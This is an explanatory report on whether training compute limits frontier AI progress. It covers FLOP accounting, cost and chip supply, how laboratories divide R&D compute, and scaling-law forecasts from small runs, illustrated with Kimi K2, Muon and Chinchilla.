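# Whether training compute limits frontier AI progress, and whether capability gains can be forecast without large training runs

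## What the question asks, and how a frontier model is made

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI train these models with a program that works through an enormous amount of text and other data, adjusting the model slightly at every step to improve its predictions. A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. The largest training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Researchers disagree about whether the supply of compute limits AI progress, and about how much small, cheap experiments can reveal in advance about a large run.

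The argument that compute limits the pace of AI progress starts from the fact that machine learning is an empirical field. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson has a sceptic say: "You need to actually run the experiments to know what works." On this view, experiments take compute, the easy ideas run out, and past a certain point more researchers hardly help if there are no free chips to test their ideas. Davidson thinks this is probably too pessimistic. Researchers might extrapolate from ever smaller experiments, design better ones, gather better data or improve the software around a model, and compute limits overall progress only if it limits all of these routes.

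There is evidence for both positions. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimates that half of them would still have been possible if compute had been capped at the amount used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the largest advances needed a great deal of compute before their value showed, above all the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. These findings are compatible because Barnett counts innovations, while Josephson weighs them by the compute they save. Josephson's weighing is rough because he tested only one small model himself and relied on published work for the rest.

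Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) connects the two disagreements. Compute may remain the limit even after AI systems take over the researchers' thinking if progress depends on experiments at the scale of the biggest models, but it limits progress less if smaller experiments are good enough.

### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It reads text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. (FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second.) A simple rule connects them for most language models:

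training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

To predict each token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 operations per parameter. Working out how each parameter should change takes about 4 more.

Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) supplies the numbers for an example. Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. It is a "mixture of experts", however: it contains many specialised sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so only 32.6 billion parameters take part in any one prediction. Those are the ones to count:

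6 × (32.6 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using all the parameters would give an answer about 32 times too high. The rule also leaves out some smaller computations, such as comparing the tokens of a long text with one another.

### One idea, from a small test to a released model

Kimi K2 used an optimizer called Muon, whose history shows what each stage of development is for. An optimizer is the rule for changing a model's parameters at each training step. The standard optimizer, AdamW, treats every parameter separately. Muon works on whole tables of parameters and evens out each update so that the model does not learn along only a few dominant directions.

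Researchers first tested the Muon optimizer at small scale. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compared it with other optimizers on a transformer of 124 million parameters, and reported that the model learned over 30% more efficiently from the same data when trained with Muon. Tests of this size are meant to show whether an idea works at all, and they take so little compute that researchers can try many ideas and discard most of them.

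The next stage is a series of tests at increasing sizes to see whether the benefit lasts. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, found at first that Muon's advantage shrank as they moved to larger models and more data, because some parameters kept growing. They added weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, and the advantage returned. They then trained models of five sizes, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and tuned AdamW's hyperparameters (the settings researchers choose before training, such as the size of each step) to make the comparison fair. Muon reached the same result with about 52% of the training compute AdamW needed.

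A rehearsal run is closer to the final run and is meant to expose faults that appear only at large scale. The same team first trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. Then, while developing Kimi K2, Moonshot trained a model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active, and hit a new problem. Its attention scores, which determine how much weight a transformer gives one token when processing another, quickly rose above 1,000. Scores that high usually cause sudden spikes in the model's error and sometimes ruin the run. The team's fix, QK-Clip, shrinks the responsible parameters whenever a score passes a threshold.

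Pretraining is the long first phase of the real run, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of data. Here the laboratory finds out whether its forecasts and precautions hold at full scale. With the threshold at 100, Kimi K2's attention scores climbed to the cap and then came down without further adjustment after about 30% of the run. The error curve showed no spikes. The 6 × parameters × tokens rule gives an idea of how far this was from the earlier experiments:

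| Run | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model in the Muon series | 399 million | 8.9 billion | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Largest model in the Muon series | 1.5 billion | 38.9 billion | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Moonlight | 2.24 billion | 5.7 trillion | 7.7 × 10²² |
| Kimi K2 | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |

Kimi K2 took almost 9,000 times as much compute as the largest model in the series, but only about 40 times as much as Moonlight.

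After pretraining, a model can continue a text but is not much use as an assistant, and post-training makes it useful and safer. Kimi K2's post-training began with fine-tuning on examples of good answers, including simulated tasks that used more than 20,000 invented software tools. Next came reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the better-graded behaviour more likely. The final training run includes post-training, so the figure of 3.0 × 10²⁴, which covers pretraining, is slightly too low for the whole run.

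Post-training shows how much practical ability a pretrained model can support. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained small models on records of human games, fine-tuned them and tested them on puzzles. Among models of the same size, those with more pretraining also did better after fine-tuning. The largest run used less than a ten-thousandth of Kimi K2's compute, so the result is only suggestive for frontier models.

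Release exposes the model to outside users and independent testers. Moonshot published Kimi K2's parameters from both before and after post-training. It first offered the successor, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), through its own services and promised to publish the parameters later in July 2026. Kimi K3 uses Attention Residuals, a newer idea that went through similar steps and lets each layer of the network draw selectively on the layers before it. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, a test model with this feature matched an ordinary one while using 20% less training compute.

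An idea that works in one laboratory may not work in another. DeepSeek adopted Muon for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). But *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model that shares some attention parameters between several parts of the network. An early version of the clipping rule drove those parameters towards zero and had to be changed. *Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success partly to luck, because Moonshot's network design and the software of the time happened to suit Muon.

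Running a trained model also takes compute, which developers call inference compute. Each token a model writes takes about 2 operations per active parameter, so reasoning for 50,000 tokens before answering uses 50 times as much compute as reasoning for 1,000. Kimi K3 launched with its "thinking effort" at the maximum, with lower settings to follow. A model's test results can improve without extra training if it works on each question for longer.

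### What "bottleneck" can mean

People who call compute a bottleneck may have any of several shortages in mind, and the remedies differ.

It may be money. A laboratory could want a larger run, find the chips on sale, and be unable to pay for them.

There may also be too few chips, or too little electricity to run them. *AI scaling*, a collection from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about 4 times a year. The industry as a whole can't outpace the supply of chips, but one company can for a while by taking a larger share. There was room for this in 2025, when OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute.

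Spending more money does not easily shorten the time needed to develop a larger model. Larger computing clusters take longer to build, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that these delays will eventually slow the growth of laboratories' total compute. Training runs could keep growing for a year or two after that if laboratories gave them a larger share of that compute, which would leave less for other work. The run itself also takes time because each step starts from the result of the one before. Kimi K2 processed 67 million tokens per step, which works out to roughly 230,000 steps. Extra chips can make each step faster, up to a point, but the steps still have to run one after another.

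The last possible shortage is in the number of experiments each researcher can run. Most of laboratories' development compute goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, partly because researchers need to check whether an idea still works at larger sizes. Even at a company with plenty of money and a huge cluster, researchers may have to wait to run their experiments.

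An input is the binding bottleneck if increasing it, with the others fixed, would speed progress most. A comment under the forum copy of Davidson's essay, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, gives two extreme cases. In one, a single slow researcher has all of today's compute, so more chips would help very little. In the other, today's research staff have only one man with an abacus to do their computing, so more researchers would help very little.

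A less extreme example shows how the limit can shift. Suppose a laboratory has 10 researchers, each able to design and interpret 4 experiments a month, and a cluster that can run 25 a month. Compute is the limit, because an eleventh researcher would add no experiments, while more chips would allow up to 15 more. Now suppose the researchers discover that experiments half the size give equally reliable answers. The same cluster can then run 50 a month, but the staff can handle only 40, so the researchers become the limit. The answer to the first question, whether compute limits progress, therefore depends heavily on whether small experiments can predict large runs.

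Real laboratories are less rigid than this, since an extra researcher might lead to better experiments even if the number of experiments stays at 25. They also have more than two inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats labour, experiment compute, inference compute, data and training compute as separate possible bottlenecks.

### What a forecast can be about

Training loss, the model's average error in predicting text, is the easiest thing to forecast. It tends to change smoothly because it averages over a vast number of tokens, but that averaging also makes it a poor measure of any particular skill.

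A benchmark score is a model's result on a fixed set of test tasks. It is closer than the loss to what people want to know, but it need not follow the loss closely. Liu and colleagues trained a version of Moonlight that differed only in using AdamW instead of Muon, and compared the two after 1.2 trillion tokens. The Muon model scored 37.2% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, against 29.3% for the AdamW model. Their scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, were almost the same (60.4% and 60.2%), and the Muon model did worse on the reasoning tasks of BBH, with 43.2% against 45.3%. This pattern could not have been predicted from the loss alone, though some of the difference may be chance, since this is a single pair of models and HumanEval has only 164 problems.

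The hardest thing to forecast is whether the next model will have a new ability, such as finding security flaws in an unfamiliar program. Someone has to think of the ability beforehand, build a test for it and decide what counts as success. If every small model scores zero on the test, there is no trend to extend. Researchers call an ability emergent when it is absent in smaller models and appears, seemingly without warning, in larger ones.

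### Gradual in compute, gradual in time

Progress can look gradual or sudden depending on whether it is plotted against training compute or time. Suppose a benchmark score rises by 5 points with every tenfold increase in training compute. On a graph where each tenfold increase has the same width, this is a straight line. If a company releases one model a year, and three successive models use 3 times, 3 times and 100 times the compute of the one before, the yearly gains are about 2.4, 2.4 and 10 points. Plotted against time, the last gain looks like a sudden jump because the company made a much larger training run, even though the relation between compute and score stayed the same.

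The reverse also happens. Moonshot tested an early version of Kimi K2 on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The model scored 23.8% after reading some source texts 10 times each, and 28.9% when it instead read 10 different rewordings of each text once, with roughly the same amount of training. On a graph of score against compute, this gain is an almost vertical jump. If laboratories find many such improvements every year, progress against time can look smooth even though each new model lies above the old compute trend.

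A capability jump is a gain much larger than expected from the earlier trend over the same interval of time or compute. A laboratory planning its next training run can forecast capability as a function of compute, since it knows roughly how much it will use. A government that wants to know what models will be able to do in two years must also forecast spending, chip deliveries and improvements in methods.

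## The cost and duration of frontier training, and how laboratories divide their compute

Once a laboratory has settled on the number of FLOP for its next run, a short formula gives a rough price. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use it to estimate what three companies spent on the models they released:

cost = FLOP / (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

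A chip's peak speed is the largest number of operations per second it can perform in theory. Real runs fall well short of this because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that they reach. Multiplying peak speed by utilisation and by 3,600, the number of seconds in an hour, gives the number of useful operations one chip performs in an hour. Dividing the run's total FLOP by that number gives the chip-hours to pay for.

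Take a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about 330 times as much as Kimi K2's pretraining. Suppose the chips have a peak speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly that of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and reach 40% of it:

10²⁷ / (2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 2.8 × 10⁸ chip-hours

Finishing the run in four months, or about 2,900 hours, would take about 95,000 chips. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, it would cost roughly $0.8 billion. Half as many chips could do the same work in eight months at the same cost.

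In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman described the training of GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, as OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs (the type of chip that most laboratories train on). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the run was also OpenAI's largest so far and took place at the company's Stargate site in Texas. According to 吕's *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026), Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that the GPU figure refers to pretraining.

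Total training compute depends on the length of the run as well as the number of chips. Under the assumptions above, 100,000 chips perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month, so two months of training would come to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and six months to 1.6 × 10²⁷. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, Nvidia's chief executive has mentioned plans for OpenAI to bring 400,000 GPUs online next.

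Even when outsiders know how many FLOP a training run used, they can only estimate its cost within a wide range. For Chinese companies, Denain and Wu assume Nvidia H800 chips with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, 15–35% utilisation in pretraining, and a price of $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour. These assumptions give a cost of $3.6 million to $17 million for Kimi K2's 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The cost of reinforcement learning is even harder to estimate. The model spends much of this phase generating answers, which uses less of a chip's capacity than pretraining does. Denain and Wu put utilisation during this phase at 5–20% in their main text, but at 1–10% in their appendix. Cost also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. A chip's theoretical speed is about 50% higher with shorter, less exact numbers, so a laboratory that can train with them may pay about a third less for the same number of operations.

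### How quickly the price has risen

Large companies often own their chips rather than rent them. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues therefore calculated costs in more than one way. They collected 45 models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute at release. For each model, they estimated how much value the chips lost during the final training run, then added 23% for networking, plus the cost of electricity. By this measure, the cost of a frontier run has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1.

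The team also estimated the cost of the same kind of runs if the developers had rented everything from a cloud provider. These costs grew at a similar rate, 2.6 times a year, but were about twice as high on average. The $0.8 billion in the example above is a rental price, so a laboratory with its own chips might pay much less.

For GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B (Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3), Cottier and colleagues went further and estimated the cost of development as a whole, including experiments and salaries:

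| Part of the development cost | Share |
|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | 47–67% |
| Research staff, including shares in the company | 29–49% |
| Energy | 2–6% |

Staff were a large expense in these projects. A laboratory pays for researchers and compute from the same budget, so it can shift money toward whichever it finds more useful.

Energy was a small share of the cost, but a laboratory still needs a site that can deliver enough power. Training Gemini Ultra took an estimated 35 megawatts, and Cottier and colleagues extrapolated that AI supercomputers would need a gigawatt by 2029. They also expected the largest training runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

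These figures are now historical. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, and that the cost of training is growing 3.5 times a year. That cost growth is above the upper end of the earlier confidence interval, but the two estimates cover different periods, so the difference doesn't prove that spending growth accelerated. The largest data centres are already approaching a gigawatt of power.

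Compute has grown faster than cost because each operation has become cheaper. The two growth rates imply that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much training compute each year as it did the year before (5 / 3.5). This is close to a separate estimate in *Trends in AI* that chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell chips.

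If both trends held for two years, the successor to the example run of 10²⁷ FLOP and $0.8 billion would use 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP and cost about $10 billion, which few organisations could afford. Chip supply is also an obstacle. The supply of new chips is growing only about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, so a run that grows fivefold a year takes twice as large a share of that supply each year.

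### Why very long runs don't pay

A laboratory short of chips could train for longer, and developers have done so. The length of frontier runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval: 1.3 to 1.5), according to an analysis of 38 models by Epoch AI. In the same analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the longest run worth doing is about nine months.

Methods and chips keep improving during a training run. If a laboratory wants a finished model by a certain date, starting earlier leaves more time for training but commits it to older methods and chips than it could use if it started later.

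A small calculation shows where the balance lies. Epoch AI assumes that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result 3 times a year, and that chip performance per dollar improves 1.35 times a year. Together, a dollar spent on a run that starts a year later goes 3 × 1.35 = 4.05 times as far. If the run lasts L years and must end on a fixed date, its result is proportional to

L × 4.05⁻ᴸ

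The first factor is the time spent training, and the second is the penalty for starting early. The product is largest when L = 1 / ln 4.05, which is 0.71 years or 8.6 months, the same as Epoch AI's central estimate. Other lengths compare with it as follows:

| Length of run | Result, relative to the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
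| 18 months | 70% |

The limit on training length is soft. A laboratory that trains for a year loses only 6% compared with the ideal length, but one that trains for 18 months would do about as well by waiting and then training for three months.

Most of the penalty for long training runs comes from better algorithms. If chips improved at the same rate but algorithms did not improve, the best run length would be more than three years. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, it would fall to less than six months. Faster algorithmic progress therefore makes very long runs less attractive, even for a laboratory that can't get more chips.

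This simple calculation treats progress as smooth, although new chips arrive in generations. It also assumes that the choices made at the start are final, but in practice a laboratory can add new chips during a run. Epoch AI estimates that the longest sensible run lasts between 6.1 and 14.2 months, and expects developers to reach that limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029.

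If training runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow more slowly unless something else made up the difference. Epoch AI credits longer runs with about a third of the growth since 2018. At more recent rates, run length grows by a factor of 1.4 a year and compute by a factor of 5, so longer runs account for about a fifth of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Without them, compute would grow about 3.6 times a year. To get back to 5, laboratories would have to expand their clusters faster or spread a run over several sites. In the example of 95,000 chips for four months, a longer run could roughly double the compute, and any further increase would take more chips.

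### Why more chips take years to arrive

A laboratory can't easily use its current data centre for a much larger run. In the interview *OpenAI's former Head of Research, Bob McGrew*, McGrew said that a pretraining run occupies the whole data centre for months and that the next model needs a different one. He said this is because each equal gain in a model's intelligence requires multiplying the compute, so runs have to keep growing by large factors.

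How long the next data centre takes depends on how much has to exist before it can open. Epoch AI estimated the delays for different levels of investment:

| What the laboratory needs | Investment | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | Less than $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
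| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

As a trend, this means each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year, though the rule is rough because it comes from a handful of typical projects. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a newer figure of 2.1 years for a gigawatt-scale data centre, which fits the table.

At current rates, training compute grows by a factor of 5 a year and cost by a factor of 3.5, so over 2.1 years compute grows about 29-fold and cost about 14-fold. A company that orders a site today and wants to stay on the trend has to plan for runs of that size before it knows whether they will be worth it. If it orders too much, it has to find another use for the chips or pay for idle ones, while a shortage takes another two years to correct.

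Investors have the same reason to be careful. Epoch AI expects them to invest in steps, each perhaps ten times as large as the last, and to look at the returns before funding the next. If a step takes longer to build, its returns arrive later and the next step starts later. By this reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive in about 2035, rather than around 2030 as OpenAI's past growth would suggest.

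There are reasons to doubt a delay of that size. xAI finished the first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is normal. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding. Epoch AI's projections for Meta's Hyperion site have also changed. Its article on delays gave an opening date of late 2029 or 2030, while *Trends in AI* projects that the site will hold the equivalent of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028. The two dates may refer to different stages of construction, but they give little reason to think that schedules are slipping.

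The largest site Epoch AI currently knows of is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI. It has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, the entire site could complete the example run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 20 days, or reach 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 8.6 months if its owner used it for nothing else.

No laboratory is likely to put every chip it has into one training run, because most of the chips do other work. If a company like SpaceXAI could do so, frontier runs would be many times larger than they are.

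### How much of the research budget goes to the final run

In 2024 OpenAI spent around $5 billion on R&D compute, and only 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. Denain and Wu found similar proportions at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026:

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
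|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the money paid for experiments at various sizes, synthetic data (training material that other models write), basic research, and models the companies never released.

The totals for the two Chinese companies come from their own accounts, but the amounts for final runs are estimates. Denain and Wu took each released model's training compute from Epoch AI's database and converted it into dollars with the formula at the start of this section. They compared spending in each period with the models released one quarter later, because a company pays for most of a model's development some months before its release.

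To account for uncertainty, a Monte Carlo simulation drew a utilisation and a price at random from the plausible ranges, calculated the cost of every model, and repeated this 50,000 times. Each draw applied the same utilisation and price to all models. This makes sense if chip prices and efficiency depend mostly on the market at the time, but it also means that errors don't cancel out between models, because a price that is too high for one model is too high for all of them.

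These estimates are highly uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the central estimate for MiniMax falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That estimate is too low, because the total still includes the experiments for Hailuo. Z.ai's total covers only what it paid to outside suppliers and not the servers it owns, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%.

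Denain and Wu leave open whether companies behind the frontier spend a larger share of their compute on final runs, which seems right with data from only three companies. Such companies might do so because they can copy what already works, but only MiniMax fits this pattern, while Z.ai doesn't. The finding that final runs take a minority of the money is much safer. It would be wrong for OpenAI only if the estimate for final runs were too low by a factor of five.

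These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP are probably different. Experiments waste more chip time than the final run because jobs fail, researchers stop to find errors, and chips sit idle between tests. If a laboratory spends $10 million on a final run at 40% utilisation and $90 million on other work at 20%, the final run gets 10% of the money but performs about 18% of the operations.

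If better forecasts let the same imaginary laboratory halve the cost of its other work, it could spend $55 million instead of $10 million on the final run without increasing its budget. The saving would be smaller in practice, since part of the $90 million pays for things like synthetic data that forecasts can't replace. Still, a laboratory has far more to gain from cheaper experiments than from a slightly cheaper final run.

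The OpenAI figure is nearly two years old, and the proportions may have changed since. Denain and Wu hoped for better data when OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic go public.

A remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggests how much compute now goes into preparing for a large training run, but the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported it in two conflicting versions in July 2026. According to the text of the article, *18个月前整个OpenAI的算力，如今只够训练一次*, the checks before one large run now take as much compute as training a whole model did 18 months earlier. According to the headline, all the compute OpenAI had 18 months earlier would now be enough for a single training run.

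Altman probably made the remark on the podcast *Invest Like the Best*. *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* (龙), a longer Chinese article, dates his appearance to 28 July 2026, and the podcast's show notes list a segment on "Bottlenecks: Compute, Research, Data". Both Chinese versions paraphrase a conversation held in English, so his actual words may differ from both.

The headline and the text are both arithmetically plausible. If training compute grows 5 times a year, it grows about 11 times in 18 months. Checks that take as much compute as a whole model did 18 months earlier would then equal about 9% of the new run. That is plausible because Moonlight, Moonshot's rehearsal model, took about 2.6% as much compute as Kimi K2 and was only one of several tests. As for the headline, if final runs used to take about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute, a run 11 times as large would use roughly as much compute as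 all of its earlier R&D. The version in the text is safer to rely on, because it is more specific and headlines tend to lose detail. If it is right, some of the experiments before a frontier run are now as large as frontier models were in early 2025.

### Customers and researchers need the same chips

Laboratories also run their finished models for customers, which can soon take more compute than training did. Processing a token for a customer takes about a third as many operations as training on one, so serving customers uses as much compute as pretraining once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For Kimi K2, that would be about 47 trillion tokens. A service with a billion users who each receive 1,000 tokens a day would reach that total in less than seven weeks.

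In August 2025, Altman told reporters that most of what OpenAI was building by then was for inference, and that without the cost of training it would be "a very profitable company" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A year later, in the interview that 龙 translated, he argued that income from inference will pay for training, and he expected a modest profit on trillions of dollars of revenue to cover the cost of large models. At a profit margin of 10%, for instance, paying for the $0.8 billion run would take $8 billion of revenue. If final runs are still a tenth of R&D compute, paying for the research behind them would take another $72 billion.

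Customers compete with researchers for chips in the short run and pay for more chips in the long run. Data centres take time to build, so a company has to guess demand in advance, and OpenAI guessed wrong. According to 龙, Altman said that the main worry in early 2025 was whether revenue would keep up with the compute that OpenAI was buying. The company started consumer apps and media products partly to use the GPUs. Demand then grew much faster than it had expected, and Altman now thinks that OpenAI did not bet enough on compute. *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute* (Podcast Alpha, 2026), a newsletter's summary of another interview from the same month, says that he had "badly undershot" on compute because the financial markets had made him too cautious.

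OpenAI then had to choose between its projects. Brockman told Stratechery that "we're so compute bottlenecked" that the company has to concentrate on a few areas, and gave the cancellation of Sora, its video generator, as an example. Altman said on Podcast Alpha that the decision freed compute for coding, even though he thought Sora would have been very successful. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026), a July interview, Brockman argued that there will never be enough compute to meet demand.

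Executives raising money for data centres have an obvious reason to say they are short of compute, so their statements alone are weak evidence. The end of Sora is stronger evidence, because OpenAI gave up a product it believed in. But a company can be short of compute even when something else is the main limit on its research. If OpenAI had twice as many chips, it might use most of them to serve customers, and its researchers might gain little.

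According to 华尔街见闻's summary, Altman says OpenAI's research was limited first by a lack of ideas, then by a lack of compute once it knew which direction to take, and later by a shortage of good data. He still considers compute the main bottleneck, but he also reports major advances in research over the previous six months.

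## Forecasting a large model's training loss from small runs

Of all the things a laboratory might want to know before a large run, the final training loss is the one that small runs predict best. A forecast takes four steps:

1. Train a series of small models with the same method and the same kind of text, varying the number of parameters and tokens.
2. Fit a formula to their final losses, which means finding the constants that bring its results closest to the measurements.
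3. Put the parameters and tokens of the planned run into the formula.
4. Carry out the large run and compare its loss with the forecast.

Researchers call such a formula a scaling law. A formula can fit the small runs closely and still mispredict a large run's loss, so the comparison in step 4 is needed to test the forecast.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the scaling law that most later work starts from. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula:

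L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain how a text will continue. A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text. With the published constants, the formula is

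L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

To test their results, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632, or about 1.94, for this model. A model with this loss gives the correct next token a probability of about 14% on average (a geometric mean).

Ten times the compute, split equally, pays for about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens. The predicted loss is then about 1.86. Repeating the step gives:

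| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 0.072 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 0.051 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.778 | 0.036 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the remaining loss above 1.69, so each gain is smaller than the last and takes ten times as much compute. A formula of this shape can't produce a sudden jump. Measured losses lie close to such curves over a very wide range of compute, which is evidence that loss does fall smoothly.

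### The best split between parameters and data

Since training compute C is about 6 × N × D, a laboratory with a fixed budget can have a larger model only if it trains on fewer tokens. To find the best split, replace D in the formula with C/(6N) and look for the N at which the loss stops falling. Setting the derivative to zero gives a simple condition:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Adding 1% to the parameters lowers the loss by about 1% of the left side, and adding 1% to the tokens lowers it by about 1% of the right side. If the right side is larger, the laboratory would do better with a smaller model and more text. Solving for N and D gives

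N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, parameters and tokens should both grow as the square root of compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) points out that the measured values of α and β are close enough that the best number of tokens per parameter stays nearly constant as compute grows.

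Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the split in two ways that don't use this formula. First, they took the lowest loss that any of their models reached at each level of compute. Second, they trained models of many sizes with the same compute and found the size with the lowest loss. These two methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50 and 0.49, compared with 0.46 from the formula. They imply about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla.

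### Why early large models had too little data

Two years earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had reached a different conclusion in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters at OpenAI and found that loss followed smooth power laws. They concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the best amount of data as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a laboratory following this rule would make its model about 5.5 times larger but add only 80% more text.

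The rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several models after it:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Chinchilla used about the same training compute as Gopher, DeepMind's previous model. It scored 67.6% on the MMLU exam questions, against 60.0% for Gopher, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. Some of this gain may have come from a better optimizer, since Chinchilla used AdamW and Gopher used the older Adam.

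Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found out why the two studies had disagreed. They reproduced the older result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then corrected one thing at a time and measured how fast the best model size appeared to grow with compute:

| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
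| Close to the original of 2020 | 0.835 |
| Counting the compute used by the model's last layer | 0.706 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.602 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.497 |

(Kaplan and colleagues' unadjusted exponent was 0.88. They arrived at 0.73 by estimating what smaller batches would have changed, and Porian and colleagues could reproduce that figure too.)

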